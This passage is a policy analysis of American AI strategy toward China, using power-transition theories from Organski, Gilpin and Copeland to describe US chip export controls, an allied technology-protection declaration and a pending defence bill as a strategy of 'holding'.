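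Trump repeated his position in Shenzhen in November, though reports differ on what he opposed. Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026) reports that he opposed "globalist regulation", while Business Standard has "robust regulation". Opposing global rules would leave room for American ones. Organski's followers would recommend offering China a real share in writing the rules, and either position makes that harder, although the two governments have begun a dialogue on AI.

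### Mostly holding

American policy most resembles holding, one of the four courses open to a declining leader. The government is trying to keep its lead in AI, restricting China's access to chips, and recruiting partners. On 15 November it signed a declaration with nine other countries on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains, according to Hindustan Times' *AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled*. American policy also includes a little sharing, through licensed sales of chips the government could have withheld, and a little bargaining, through the dialogue.

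Copeland would call this containment. It also fits Gilpin's preference for raising resources and sharing costs with allies, but it includes few of the concessions that he thought a leader could most safely make while it was strong. Organski's two routes to peace are a wide margin of power and a satisfied challenger. The government has chosen the first, and that choice is hard to defend unless AI raises American growth far more than Chinese growth.

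More of this policy may soon become law. In late November, Reuters expected Congress to pass its annual defence bill in December, possibly including the Chip Security Act. A law is harder to reverse than a Commerce Department rule, so even a modest new restriction could make denial look more permanent to Beijing, despite Bessent saying the existing limits are enough.
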